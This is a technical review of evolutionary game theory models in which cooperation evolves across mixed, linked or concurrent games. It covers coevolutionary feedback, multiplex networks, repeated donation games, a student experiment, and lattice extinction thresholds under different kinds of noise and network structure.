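In a well-mixed population, players have no lasting partners with whom to improve a game, but everyone's behaviour can change the game for all. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, make each payoff a weighted average of two games:

current game = (1 − x) × game 1 + x × game 2

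where x is the share of cooperators. Suppose game 1 is the snowdrift game and game 2 the prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. The dilemma becomes harsher as cooperation spreads, and cooperators' lead over defectors is

0.5 − 2x + x²

This is positive when cooperators are rare and reaches zero at x = 0.29, where the population settles. If the games change places, so that cooperation makes the dilemma milder, the lead becomes −0.5 + x − x², which is negative for every x, so cooperators die out.

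Rewarding cooperation with a milder game fails here because the reward comes too late. The payoff for cooperating with a defector matters most when defectors are common, but the game is then close to the prisoner's dilemma. Making the game harsher as cooperation spreads works better because cooperators play the snowdrift game while defectors are still common.

In the first case, cooperation settles at 29%, with a weight of 71% on the snowdrift game and 29% on the prisoner's dilemma. A population that always played this mixture would also settle at 29% cooperation. The feedback determines which mixture the population reaches, but it does not raise cooperation above the level that a fixed version of that mixture would produce.

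Feedback between the level of cooperation and the game can stabilise a level that would be unstable if the game were fixed. In one example from Quetti and colleagues, game 1 has T = 0.25 and S = 0.4, so cooperation always gives the higher payoff, and game 2 is a harsh prisoner's dilemma with T = 2 and S = −1. The population settles at 34% cooperation, where the current game is a stag hunt with T of about 0.85 and S of about −0.08. In a fixed stag hunt with these payoffs, 34% would be a tipping point, and any small change would grow until everyone cooperated or everyone defected. With feedback, a few extra cooperators push the game towards the prisoner's dilemma, which reduces their number again. Quetti and colleagues call such cases chimera games.

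This correction works only if the game responds quickly. In the same example, if the game responds to the share of cooperators with a delay of more than about 4.2 time units, both cooperation and the game oscillate.

If the weight of game 2 is x² instead of x, the game stays close to game 1 until many players cooperate. In the example that moves from the snowdrift game to the prisoner's dilemma, this raises the final share of cooperators from 29% to 40%, because the milder snowdrift game lasts longer as cooperation spreads. For some other pairs of games, the same change makes the outcome depend on how many players cooperated at the start.

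## Players who take part in both games

In models where two groups play different games, each player belongs to one group, and a parameter such as κ or p links the groups. Some other models have no groups, and every player takes part in both games with a separate strategy for each, as when the same colleagues work together on two projects. The games in these models affect each other only through their shared players.

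In a well-mixed population, each game generally has the same long-run outcome as it would if played alone, and the same can hold in structured populations when selection is weak. Cooperation can rise when players have fixed neighbours, or when they meet the same partner repeatedly and can respond to a defection in one game by defecting in the other. In one experiment, however, students cooperated less in each game when they played two games than when they played one.

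### Which results carry over

On mixed lattices, cooperation depends largely on snowdrift players acting as leaders. If everyone plays both games, no player has a better payoff table than another, so this explanation does not apply. For the same reason, defectors in one group cannot exploit cooperators in another.

Results about shared earnings do apply to players who take part in both games. *Dynamical reciprocity in interacting games* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) places players on a square lattice, where each plays two games with the same four neighbours. When a player revises its strategy for one game, it weights its earnings in that game by 1 − θ and its earnings in the other by θ. This is Jin and Wang's rule with each player as its own partner, and the two models are mathematically identical. Overlapping clusters therefore matter here too, and they consist of players who cooperate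 in both games.

In a well-mixed population, θ has no effect on where cooperation settles. The equations of Liang and colleagues assume that players copy both strategies together and compare total earnings, so θ cancels out. Let x₁ be the share who cooperate in game 1. Let f_CD be the share who cooperate in game 1 and defect in game 2, and similarly for the other three combinations. If L₁ and L₂ are cooperators' leads over defectors in the two games, then

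dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)L₁ + (f_CC f_DD − f_CD f_DC)L₂

Game 2 has an effect only through the second term, which is zero if players' choices in the two games are statistically independent. For example, if 40% cooperate in each game and the choices are independent, both products are 0.0576, so they cancel.

Suppose everyone uses the same strategy in two games, a prisoner's dilemma and a snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. Cooperators' total lead is −0.5 + (0.5 − x) = −x, twice their lead in the average game, so they die out in both. But a newcomer who cooperates only in the snowdrift game does better than everyone else while less than half the population cooperates in that game. Such players spread until half the population cooperates in the snowdrift game and nobody does in the prisoner's dilemma, as if the games were separate.

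### Fixed neighbours

On the lattice, with two weak prisoner's dilemmas at T = 1.1 and K = 0.1, cooperators die out if θ = 0, and their share grows as θ increases. At θ = 1, more than 80% of players cooperate at every T from 0 to 2 and every S from −1 to 1. When one game is a prisoner's dilemma and the other a snowdrift game, cooperation rises in both, whereas copying between separate networks lowered it in the snowdrift game.

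At θ = 1, a player's earnings in one game affect only whether others copy its strategy in the other game. Suppose one player cooperates only in game 1 and a neighbour cooperates only in game 2. The first player earns more in game 2 by exploiting the neighbour, which makes the neighbour likely to copy its cooperation in game 1. Defection in game 2 therefore helps cooperation spread in game 1.

The effect reverses between clusters of such players. At a straight border with T = 1.1, a player from the cluster that cooperates only in game 2 earns 3 in that game, while the player across the border earns 1.1. The player who earns less therefore tends to copy the other's defection in game 1. When players who cooperate in both games meet players who defect in both, the defectors have the advantage in single encounters, but clustering favours the cooperators.

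The timing of different contacts between players helps cooperation. For about the first ten steps, before clusters form, players who cooperate only in one game meet players who cooperate only in the other more often than full cooperators meet full defectors. Contact between full cooperators and full defectors becomes more common later, when clusters protect the cooperators.

The high figures at θ = 1 need some caution because they are averages over many runs. If chance decided which game became more cooperative in each run, the averages would hide a split like the one Jin and Wang found between lattices.

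Liang and colleagues also found conditions that weaken or reverse the benefit. If players revise one strategy much more often than the other, cooperation declines in the game whose strategy they revise less often. At θ = 0.5, it declines in both games once players revise one strategy more than about ten times as often as the other. Under some other copying rules, θ = 1 lowered cooperation in stag hunts and in harmony games, where cooperating always yields a higher payoff than defecting.

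### When adding up earnings changes nothing

In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, Chen, Chen and Fu (2026) show that network structure alone does not make one game's payoffs affect the other. Each player in their model has two traits, such as blood type and hair colour, and plays one game with everyone who shares the first trait and another with everyone who shares the second. Each game forms a layer of a multiplex network, in which the same players appear in every layer but with different neighbours.

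A strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one per layer. Players reproduce in proportion to exp(β × total earnings), and each offspring replaces a random member of the whole population. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy and traits, apart from occasional mutations. Selection favours cooperation in a layer if players cooperate there more than half the time on average, since half is the level that mutation alone would produce. When selection is weak, this happens if

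gR + S > T + gP

where

g = (μ + ν + 1)[H(μ + 2ν + 3) + ν(μ + ν + 2)] / ((μ + ν + 3)[H(μ + 1) + ν(μ + ν + 2)])

H is the number of possible values, or phenotypes, of the layer's trait. The rates μ and ν are the chances that an offspring's strategy or phenotype mutates, multiplied by the population size. Although reproduction depends on total earnings, the other layer's payoffs appear nowhere in the condition. With μ = ν = 1 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives:

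| Phenotypes | g | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation favoured if | Snowdrift game: cooperation favoured if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Never | T < 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.32 | T < 1.12 | T < 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.6 | T < 1.4 | T < 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | T < 1.6 | T < 2 |

More phenotypes help cooperation because they divide the population into smaller sets. Players who share a phenotype often inherited it from a recent common ancestor, along with the same strategy, so cooperators meet each other more often.

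The other layer's payoffs have no net effect because their influence cancels out over time. At any moment, the players who cooperate in one layer may happen to use better strategies in the other, which helps cooperation spread. Under weak selection, defectors get the same advantage by chance just as often. If one trait limits which values the other can take, H counts only the permitted values. The second layer can then affect the outcome through its trait, but still not through its payoffs.

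This separation depends most on weak selection. The derivation also assumes a large population, earnings that add up, and offspring that can replace anyone. In simulations of 50 players, Chen and colleagues combined a prisoner's dilemma with a snowdrift game and increased β. Cooperation in each game fell below its level when that game was played alone, most clearly at intermediate β. Combining two identical prisoner's dilemmas also lowered cooperation, but by less than doubling β in a single game did.

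Under stronger selection, a strategy in one layer can spread or disappear because of the strategy inherited with it. But the formula for g implies that, at the payoffs in these simulations, selection already opposed cooperation in both games, though only slightly in the snowdrift game. The simulations do not show whether a second game would also lower cooperation where selection favours it.

When players copy their neighbours, adding up earnings across layers can raise or lower cooperation. Matamalas, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues (2015), in *Strategical incoherence regulates cooperation in social dilemmas on multiplex networks*, had 1,000 players play the same game on up to ten layers, with different random neighbours in each. Players revised their strategy in one layer at a time by comparing their total earnings with a neighbour's. They never copied a neighbour who had earned less,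 so selection was not weak.

As the number of layers increased, cooperation rose in the prisoner's dilemma but fell in the snowdrift game, from 73% on one layer to 66% on ten, averaged over all the payoffs tested. It fell even in the harmony game, from 100% to 91%. A player who defects in one layer can have high total earnings because it cooperates in the others, and neighbours who see only the total may copy the defection. Total earnings are a poor guide to what works in any one layer, so losing strategies last longer, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and defection in the harmony game.

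### Using one game to discipline a partner in the other

Two people who meet repeatedly can link the games through their decisions. Donahue and colleagues let pairs play two donation games round after round. Cooperating costs 1 in either game and gives the partner 5 in the first and 3 in the second.

Without the link, a strategy has four probabilities: for each game, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated there and the chance after the partner defected there. With the link, each response can depend on the partner's last action in both games, so a strategy has eight. Players may still choose to treat the games separately. Simulated populations of 50 began with everyone defecting, then copied successful strategies by the Fermi rule and occasionally tried random new ones. Average cooperation was much higher with the link:

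| | First game (benefit 5) | Second game (benefit 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| Linked | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Cooperative players in the linked version learned to respond to a defection in either game by cooperating less in both. This works because a player has more to withhold in the more valuable game. A defector saves 1, so the partner must take away at least 1 to deter defection. In the second game alone, the partner must withhold cooperation a third of the time, since 3 × 1/3 = 1. In the first game, withholding it a fifth of the time takes away the same amount.

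In general, let w₁ and w₂ be the chances that a player withholds cooperation in each game after its partner defected only in the second. If the benefits are b₁ and b₂ and cooperating in the second game costs c₂, the defection does not pay when

b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ ≥ c₂

The link helps more when the second game is less valuable. If that game's benefit were only 1.2, players without the link would have to withhold cooperation in it 83% of the time. With the link, withholding cooperation 20% of the time in the first game would still be enough.

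A partner can also defect in both games at once, which saves 2. Partly for this reason, linking identical games does not make any new outcome stable, but it increases the number of strategies that can sustain full cooperation, so populations find one more easily and keep it longer. A fully cooperative strategy withstood about 1,000 random newcomers before one displaced it when the games were unlinked, and more than 18,000 when they were linked.

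Linking the games also helps players who remember their own last actions as well as their partner's. Without the link, these players often cooperate in a game only if both players did the same thing there last time. This strategy is stable if the benefit is at least twice the cost in every game. Linked players tend to cooperate in every game if the two players' actions matched in each game last time, and to defect in every game otherwise. This strategy is stable as long as the total benefit is at least twice the total cost. For example, two games with benefits of 4 and 1.5 and a cost of 1 each meet the second condition but not the first.

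Linking games helps most in strict dilemmas. Linking two snowdrift games raised players' earnings, though not always to the maximum. When one game was a coordination game, in which people can cooperate without any threat, linking could slightly reduce cooperation.

### Students playing two games at once

*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) tested this theory with people. The researchers first simulated players who compare their current strategy with a random alternative instead of copying others. Playing two games with the same partner raised cooperation above the single-game level, as Donahue and colleagues had found, while playing them with different partners lowered it.

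Mental shortcuts could push cooperation with the same partner below the single-game level. This could happen if players tended to take the same action in both games, or if they judged a new strategy only by its effect on the game they were revising. Confusing which game a partner had defected in had the opposite effect, because it gave players another reason to treat both games alike.

The experiment included 316 students at the University of Exeter. A student who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 4 in the high game or 3 in the low game. Some students played one game with one partner, and the others played both games, either with the same partner or with a different partner in each. They played at least 20 rounds and saw their partners' choices after each round.

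| | High game | Low game |
|---|---|---|
| One game only | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Both games, same partner | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Both games, different partners | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Players cooperated less when they played a second game, whether with the same partner or a different one. In the high game, both differences were significant (p = 0.004 and 0.006). In the low game, one was significant (p = 0.007) and the other was just short of significance (p = 0.056), but the paper's text and labels are inconsistent about which result belongs to which partner condition.

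Students with the same partner did link the games. In the high game, they cooperated about 90% of the time after the partner had cooperated in both games, but only 65% after the partner had defected in the low game alone. With different partners, the corresponding figures were 86% and 84%. The regression that Rossetti and colleagues fitted to the choices of students with the same partner also shows what each course of action would earn against an average participant:

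| Player's actions every round | Partner cooperates in high game | Partner cooperates in low game | Player's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in both | 90% | 88% | 2.25 |
| Cooperates only in high game | 65% | 34% | 1.61 |
| Cooperates only in low game | 39% | 44% | 0.88 |
| Defects in both | 20% | 18% | 1.34 |

Full cooperation would have earned the most points. With different partners, by the same calculation, spending 2 points on cooperation in the low game returned only about 1.75. So linking seems to have created the incentive that the theory predicts, yet students with the same partner cooperated no more than those with different partners. The regression may overstate the incentive because some pairs were more cooperative than others, which looks the same in the data as students responding to their partners.

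Failed reciprocity cannot fully explain the drop, because cooperation was already lower in the first round, before anyone had a partner's behaviour to respond to. In that round, 79% of students cooperated in the high game when it was their only game, against 64% and 66% in the two conditions where they played both. The low game showed a similar gap, though only two of the four first-round differences were significant. Students with two games may have been spreading a limited willingness to give over twice as many decisions. Those who played both games with the same partner cooperated about 1.15 times per round in total, compared with at most 0.79 for those with one game.

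The benefits were also much smaller than in the simulations, at 2 and 1.5 times the cost instead of 5 and 3 times. A larger difference between the games might have made the link more useful. Still, the experiment does not support Liang and colleagues' advice that people should take part in as many games as possible to increase cooperation. It does not test their model directly, because the effect they found requires a network of neighbours.

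Other experiments are consistent with a valuable game increasing cooperation in a less valuable one. In a study by Angelovski and colleagues, described in the supplement to Rossetti and colleagues, people arranged in a circle played a separate public goods game with each of their two neighbours. When one game had a high incentive to contribute and the other a low one, people contributed as much as when both had the high incentive. Everyone in the study played two games, so the result does not rule out a drop in cooperation when people go from one game to two.

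## How linked games compare with a single game in space

Cooperators can survive on a lattice with one game and no link, so the effect of linking different games is only the cooperation it adds beyond that. With low noise and four neighbours per player, mixing the prisoner's dilemma with the snowdrift game raises the threshold at which cooperators go extinct from about 1.04 to about 1.225. A strong link to neighbours' earnings raises it to 1.42 with only one game. It is unclear how far these two gains add up, because the published thresholds do not cover every combination of one or two games with and without a link.

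### The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice

Nowak and May's 1992 model was deterministic once the starting strategies were set. Each player played its eight neighbours, and then all players simultaneously adopted the strategy of the highest earner in their neighbourhood, themselves included. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a 2007 review by György Szabó and Gábor Fáth, explains what happens along a straight border in the weak prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, the border defectors earn less than the cooperators they face and switch. Above 5/3, the border stops moving, and the border cooperators keep cooperating until 3T exceeds 8, because their neighbours behind the border earn 8.

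Cooperators in a block of at least three by three players can therefore survive up to T = 8/3, as *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) notes. In a three-by-three block, the central player earns 8 and all the others are its neighbours.

These thresholds hold only without noise. When players revise their strategies one at a time and sometimes make mistakes, borders become ragged, which favours defectors. On a square lattice with four neighbours and the Fermi rule, cooperators die out at T = 1.073 if K = 0.4. At K = 0.1, the value used in most simulations of linked games, they are already close to extinction at T = 1.036, so the threshold is about 1.04.

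A small change to the single game can shift this benchmark a lot. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, used the same noise and the same four neighbours, but their players also play against themselves, which adds 1 to every cooperator's earnings and nothing to any defector's. They obtained a threshold of 1.847.

### The snowdrift game on a lattice

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that space often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. Studies usually set T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r is the ratio of cost to benefit, so that the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population settles at 1 − r. In 2011 Wang and colleagues explained why the snowdrift game differs from the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators form large, compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma but only small, thread-like ones in the snowdrift game, because there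 a player does better by doing the opposite of its neighbours.

Space can hurt cooperation when a cooperator is alone. In a well-mixed population, rare cooperators do better than defectors because most defectors hardly ever meet a cooperator. On a lattice, only a lone cooperator's four neighbors can copy it, and all four are exploiting it. The cooperator earns 4(1 − r) and each neighbor earns 1 + r, so the cooperator earns less than they do when r is above 0.6. At r = 0.7 it earns 1.2 and they each earn 1.7, although a well-mixed population would keep 30% cooperators at the same r.

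Space does not always reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity and the small-world property* (2024) reports simulations in which some payoffs led to full cooperation, which never happens in a well-mixed population. Raising the number of neighbours from 4 to 16 narrowed the range of payoffs that led to full cooperation and widened the range in which cooperators and defectors coexist. In simulations by Wang and colleagues (2011), having more neighbours let cooperators survive at a higher r in the snowdrift game but made their survival harder in the prisoner's dilemma.

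The effect of space also depends on how players revise their strategies. Suppose players switch, one at a time, to whichever strategy would earn more against their current neighbours. At r = 0.9, cooperating then earns more than defecting only if no neighbour cooperates. Once nobody wants to switch, every defector has at least one cooperating neighbour. Each cooperator has only four neighbours, so at least a fifth of the players must be cooperating, twice the 10% in a well-mixed population. If players copied each other instead, a lone cooperator would earn 0.4 while its neighbours earned 1.9, and it would soon switch.

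The same reasoning applies to defectors at r = 0.1. At least a fifth of players defect, so cooperation is at most 80%, compared with 90% in a well-mixed population. Sysi-Aho and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind in 2005 and found very different levels of cooperation than when players copy each other. A snowdrift group on a lattice may therefore start with more or less cooperation than the replicator equation predicts, which affects how much it can lose through a link.

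### One game or two, with and without a link

To separate the effect of a second game from the effect of a link, researchers would need to run the same model with one game and with two, each with and without the link. All four versions would need the same temptation, noise, network and copying rule. The one-game versions should use the average of the two games, so that the mixture is neither harsher nor milder on average. If the link then raises cooperation more with two games than with one, its effect depends on the difference between the games.

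The link to neighbours' earnings comes closest to such a comparison. These are the extinction thresholds on a square lattice with K = 0.1 and no resource transfer:

| | No link | Weak link (μ = 0.2) | Full link (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game (weak prisoner's dilemma) | about 1.04 | no figure | 1.42 |
| Two games (σ = 0.2) | about 1.225 | about 1.225 | no figure |

At μ = 0.2, the missing case is one game with the link. At μ = 1, it is two games with the link.

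Adding a second game without a link raises the highest T at which cooperators survive by about 0.19, while fully linking groups that play only one game raises it by 0.38. If these gains added up, cooperators in two games with a full link would survive up to about T = 1.6. The true figure may well be lower, because a full link removes some of the advantage that snowdrift cooperators have over other cooperators.

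The table's two-game figures come from Sun and colleagues, the figure for one game with a full link comes from the 2011 model of Wang and colleagues, and the threshold for one game without a link comes from the 2007 review. The noise is the same throughout, but a larger σ would raise the two-game figures.

Sun and colleagues conclude that their multigame sustains cooperation at higher temptations than earlier single-game models do. Most of their runs include resource transfer, which also raises the threshold, so anyone comparing those runs with the single-game threshold of 1.04 would wrongly attribute to the second game a gain that comes from resource transfer. They also ran one game with resource transfer at several values of μ, which is the right control, but they plotted the results without giving thresholds.

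The known thresholds for networks that share earnings come from models in which both networks play the same game. Linking each player to several players on the other lattice raised the threshold from about 1.04 to as much as 1.16, so sharing earnings can also have this effect without a second game.

Encounters between groups are different. In a well-mixed population whose members copy only within their own group, the equations give all four cases. With T = 1.5, σ = 0.5 and groups of equal size, the overall shares of cooperators are:

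| | No encounters between groups (κ = 0) | Half of encounters between groups (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prisoner's dilemma in both groups | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma in one group, snowdrift in the other | 25% | 50% |

This link raises cooperation only when the groups play different games, because only snowdrift players respond to defectors from outside by cooperating more.

### How the baseline changes the result

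The 50% in this table can look like a large gain or no gain at all:

| Compared with | Cooperators in the baseline | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone playing the average game | 0% | 50 points |
| The two groups kept apart | 25% | 25 points |
| Everyone playing the snowdrift game | 50% | none |

Comparing the linked population with one that plays the average game tests whether it matters that payoffs differ between people. Comparing it with separate groups tests whether contact between the groups matters. Comparing it with the snowdrift baseline tests whether it does as well as a population in which nobody faces the harsher dilemma.

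Amaral and colleagues mixed two prisoner's dilemmas, with S = −0.1 and S = −0.5, on a scale-free network. Cooperation was the same as in a single game with the average value, S = −0.3. The mixture therefore supports more cooperation than the harsher game alone and less than the milder one.

Cooperation in the mixed lattice of Sun and colleagues is higher than when everyone plays the average game, but it also rises with the share of snowdrift players. When most players had the snowdrift game, cooperation spread through nearly the whole population. Switching the prisoner's dilemma players to the snowdrift game would thus raise cooperation more than mixing them with snowdrift players does. A mixture is therefore a good outcome only relative to the prisoner's dilemma or the average game, although switching may not be possible in practice, since people can rarely choose which dilemma they face.

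### More cooperation can mean lower earnings

Cooperation and earnings can also move in opposite directions. At T = 1.8 and σ = 0.8, two cooperators earn a total of 2 in either game. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the pair earns 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 if the cooperator plays the snowdrift game, but only 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 if it plays the prisoner's dilemma.

Average earnings in the snowdrift game then depend on where the cooperators are. These are the average earnings per encounter on a large square lattice where everyone plays the same game:

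| Arrangement | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Half cooperate, in one large block | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half cooperate, scattered at random | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Half cooperate, in a chessboard pattern | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Everyone cooperates | 1 | 1 |

At these payoffs, each cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma adds the same amount to total earnings wherever it is, so the share of cooperators exactly measures how well the population does. It is a poor measure in the snowdrift game, where two defectors earn nothing and two cooperators earn less together than a mixed pair. The clusters that protect cooperators therefore lower total earnings by leaving fewer mixed pairs.

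More cooperation lowers total earnings only in certain cases. If a snowdrift defector with four cooperating neighbours switches to cooperation, total earnings from its four encounters fall from 10.4 to 8. If it has three, they rise from 7.8 to 8.6. When T + σ is below 2, a switch to cooperation always raises the total, whatever the neighbours play. At T = 1.1 and σ = 0.2, a common choice in simulations, the level of cooperation is therefore a reasonable guide to total earnings. It is less reliable at the large values of σ where mixed lattices look most successful.

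Several simulations agree with this. Wang and colleagues found in 2014 that average earnings rose with cooperation on their mixed lattice. Amaral and colleagues found that average earnings in their mixtures matched those in the average game as long as the two games were similar. In *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009) found that cooperation and average earnings in the weak prisoner's dilemma peaked at almost the same level of noise.

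Links make it even more important to look at earnings, because a gain in one group often comes with a loss in the other. Suppose that two equally large groups meet at random, again with T = 1.8 and σ = 0.8, and that a link moves them from the first row of this table to the second:

| Cooperators, prisoner's dilemma group | Cooperators, snowdrift group | Mean earnings, prisoner's dilemma group | Mean earnings, snowdrift group | Mean over both |
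|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Overall cooperation stays at 50%, but mean earnings fall by more than a fifth. The prisoner's dilemma group, where cooperation has increased, bears the whole loss. Its members have fewer snowdrift cooperators to exploit, and half of them now lose 0.8 each time they meet a defector.

Linking the games can look like a success if a study reports only the gain in the prisoner's dilemma group. The overall effect also depends on group sizes. If the prisoner's dilemma group is a quarter of the population, a loss of 5 percentage points among everyone else outweighs a gain of 10 points in that group.

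A comparison of linked games with a single game should use earnings rather than success. When each player's success includes their partner's full earnings as well as their own, total success is twice total earnings even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

### Noise

The single-game benchmark itself depends on noise. On the square lattice, these are the thresholds for the weak prisoner's dilemma:

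| Noise K | Extinction threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.084 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | about 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.073 |
| 1.15 | 1.03 |

In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki found that the threshold is highest at a noise level of about K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as noise becomes very weak or very strong.

Studies at a noise level of K = 0.1 compare linked games with a single game that has much less cooperation than it would at the best noise level. Linking can raise cooperation just by changing the effective noise. Under Jin and Wang's rule for shared earnings, for instance, a lattice with α = 0.4 and equally rich partners behaves as if K were 0.17 instead of 0.1, which is closer to the best level for cooperation. To rule this out, a study could compare the linked lattices with an isolated lattice at the higher noise.

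In the 2007 review, the highest threshold at any noise level is about 1.1. The thresholds of 1.16 for shared earnings and 1.225 for two games are both higher, so something other than better-tuned noise must be helping cooperators.

A link's benefit at one noise level (K) may not carry over to another. In the 2011 model of Wang and colleagues, the threshold was lowest at about K = 0.4 when a player's success was the higher of its own earnings and its neighbours' average. When success was the average of the two, cooperators did best at about K = 0.15. The ordinary lattice is near its best for cooperation at about K = 0.4, so the link probably helps less there than at K = 0.1, where Sun and colleagues tested it.

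Players may also settle on a noise level that helps cooperation when there is no link between groups. In the 2009 model of Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov, players copied each other's noise level K as well as their strategies. Everyone ended up with the same K, and cooperation at that value was close to the highest possible for the given temptation. A single game in which players can adapt K this way is a tougher benchmark than one with K fixed at 0.1.

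### Updating rules and networks

The shape of the lattice can matter more than a second game, even if the number of neighbours stays the same. On the kagome lattice, each player has four neighbours and belongs to two triangles that share only that player. As noise disappears, the threshold approaches 1.5 on the kagome lattice but falls to 1 on the square lattice.

Triangles help because a group of three cooperators can expand from its corners. Suppose all three players in one triangle cooperate, and one of them also belongs to a triangle with two defectors. If one of those defectors switches to cooperation, the shared player has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The remaining defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, so it tends to copy the shared player if T is below 1.5.

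Some results for linked games have held up on other networks and under other copying rules. *Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation* reports that cooperation was also highest with an intermediate share of linked players on a triangular lattice, and when both networks played the snowdrift game. The same was true when players copied their most successful neighbour, or copied better-earning neighbours with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. The researchers showed this at a temptation of 1.4 for copying the best and 1.06 for proportional copying. The advantage of an intermediate share seems fairly robust, but a threshold measured under one copying rule is a poor guide to the threshold under another.

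The effect of the number of neighbours is harder to judge. In 2010, Wang and colleagues found that in a single prisoner's dilemma, giving more weight to neighbours' earnings raised the threshold at every neighbourhood size they tried. Cooperators did best with an intermediate number of neighbours when the weight was low and with few when it was high. In the snowdrift game, however, larger neighbourhoods help cooperators survive. More neighbours might therefore weaken cooperation in one group of a mixed lattice and strengthen it in the other. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested this, because every player in their mixed lattices had four neighbours.

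Sun and colleagues tested their link on random and small-world networks, where it raised the threshold. Comparing this with single-game results on such networks needs care, because in their model a randomly chosen player tries to pass its strategy to a neighbour, while in most others the chosen player copies a neighbour's strategy. The two rules are equivalent on a lattice. When some players have more neighbours than others, the well-connected ones face more attempts to convert them under Sun and colleagues' rule, but others consider copying them more often under the usual one. Well-connected cooperators, who protect cooperation in many single-game models, are therefore easier to displace in theirs.
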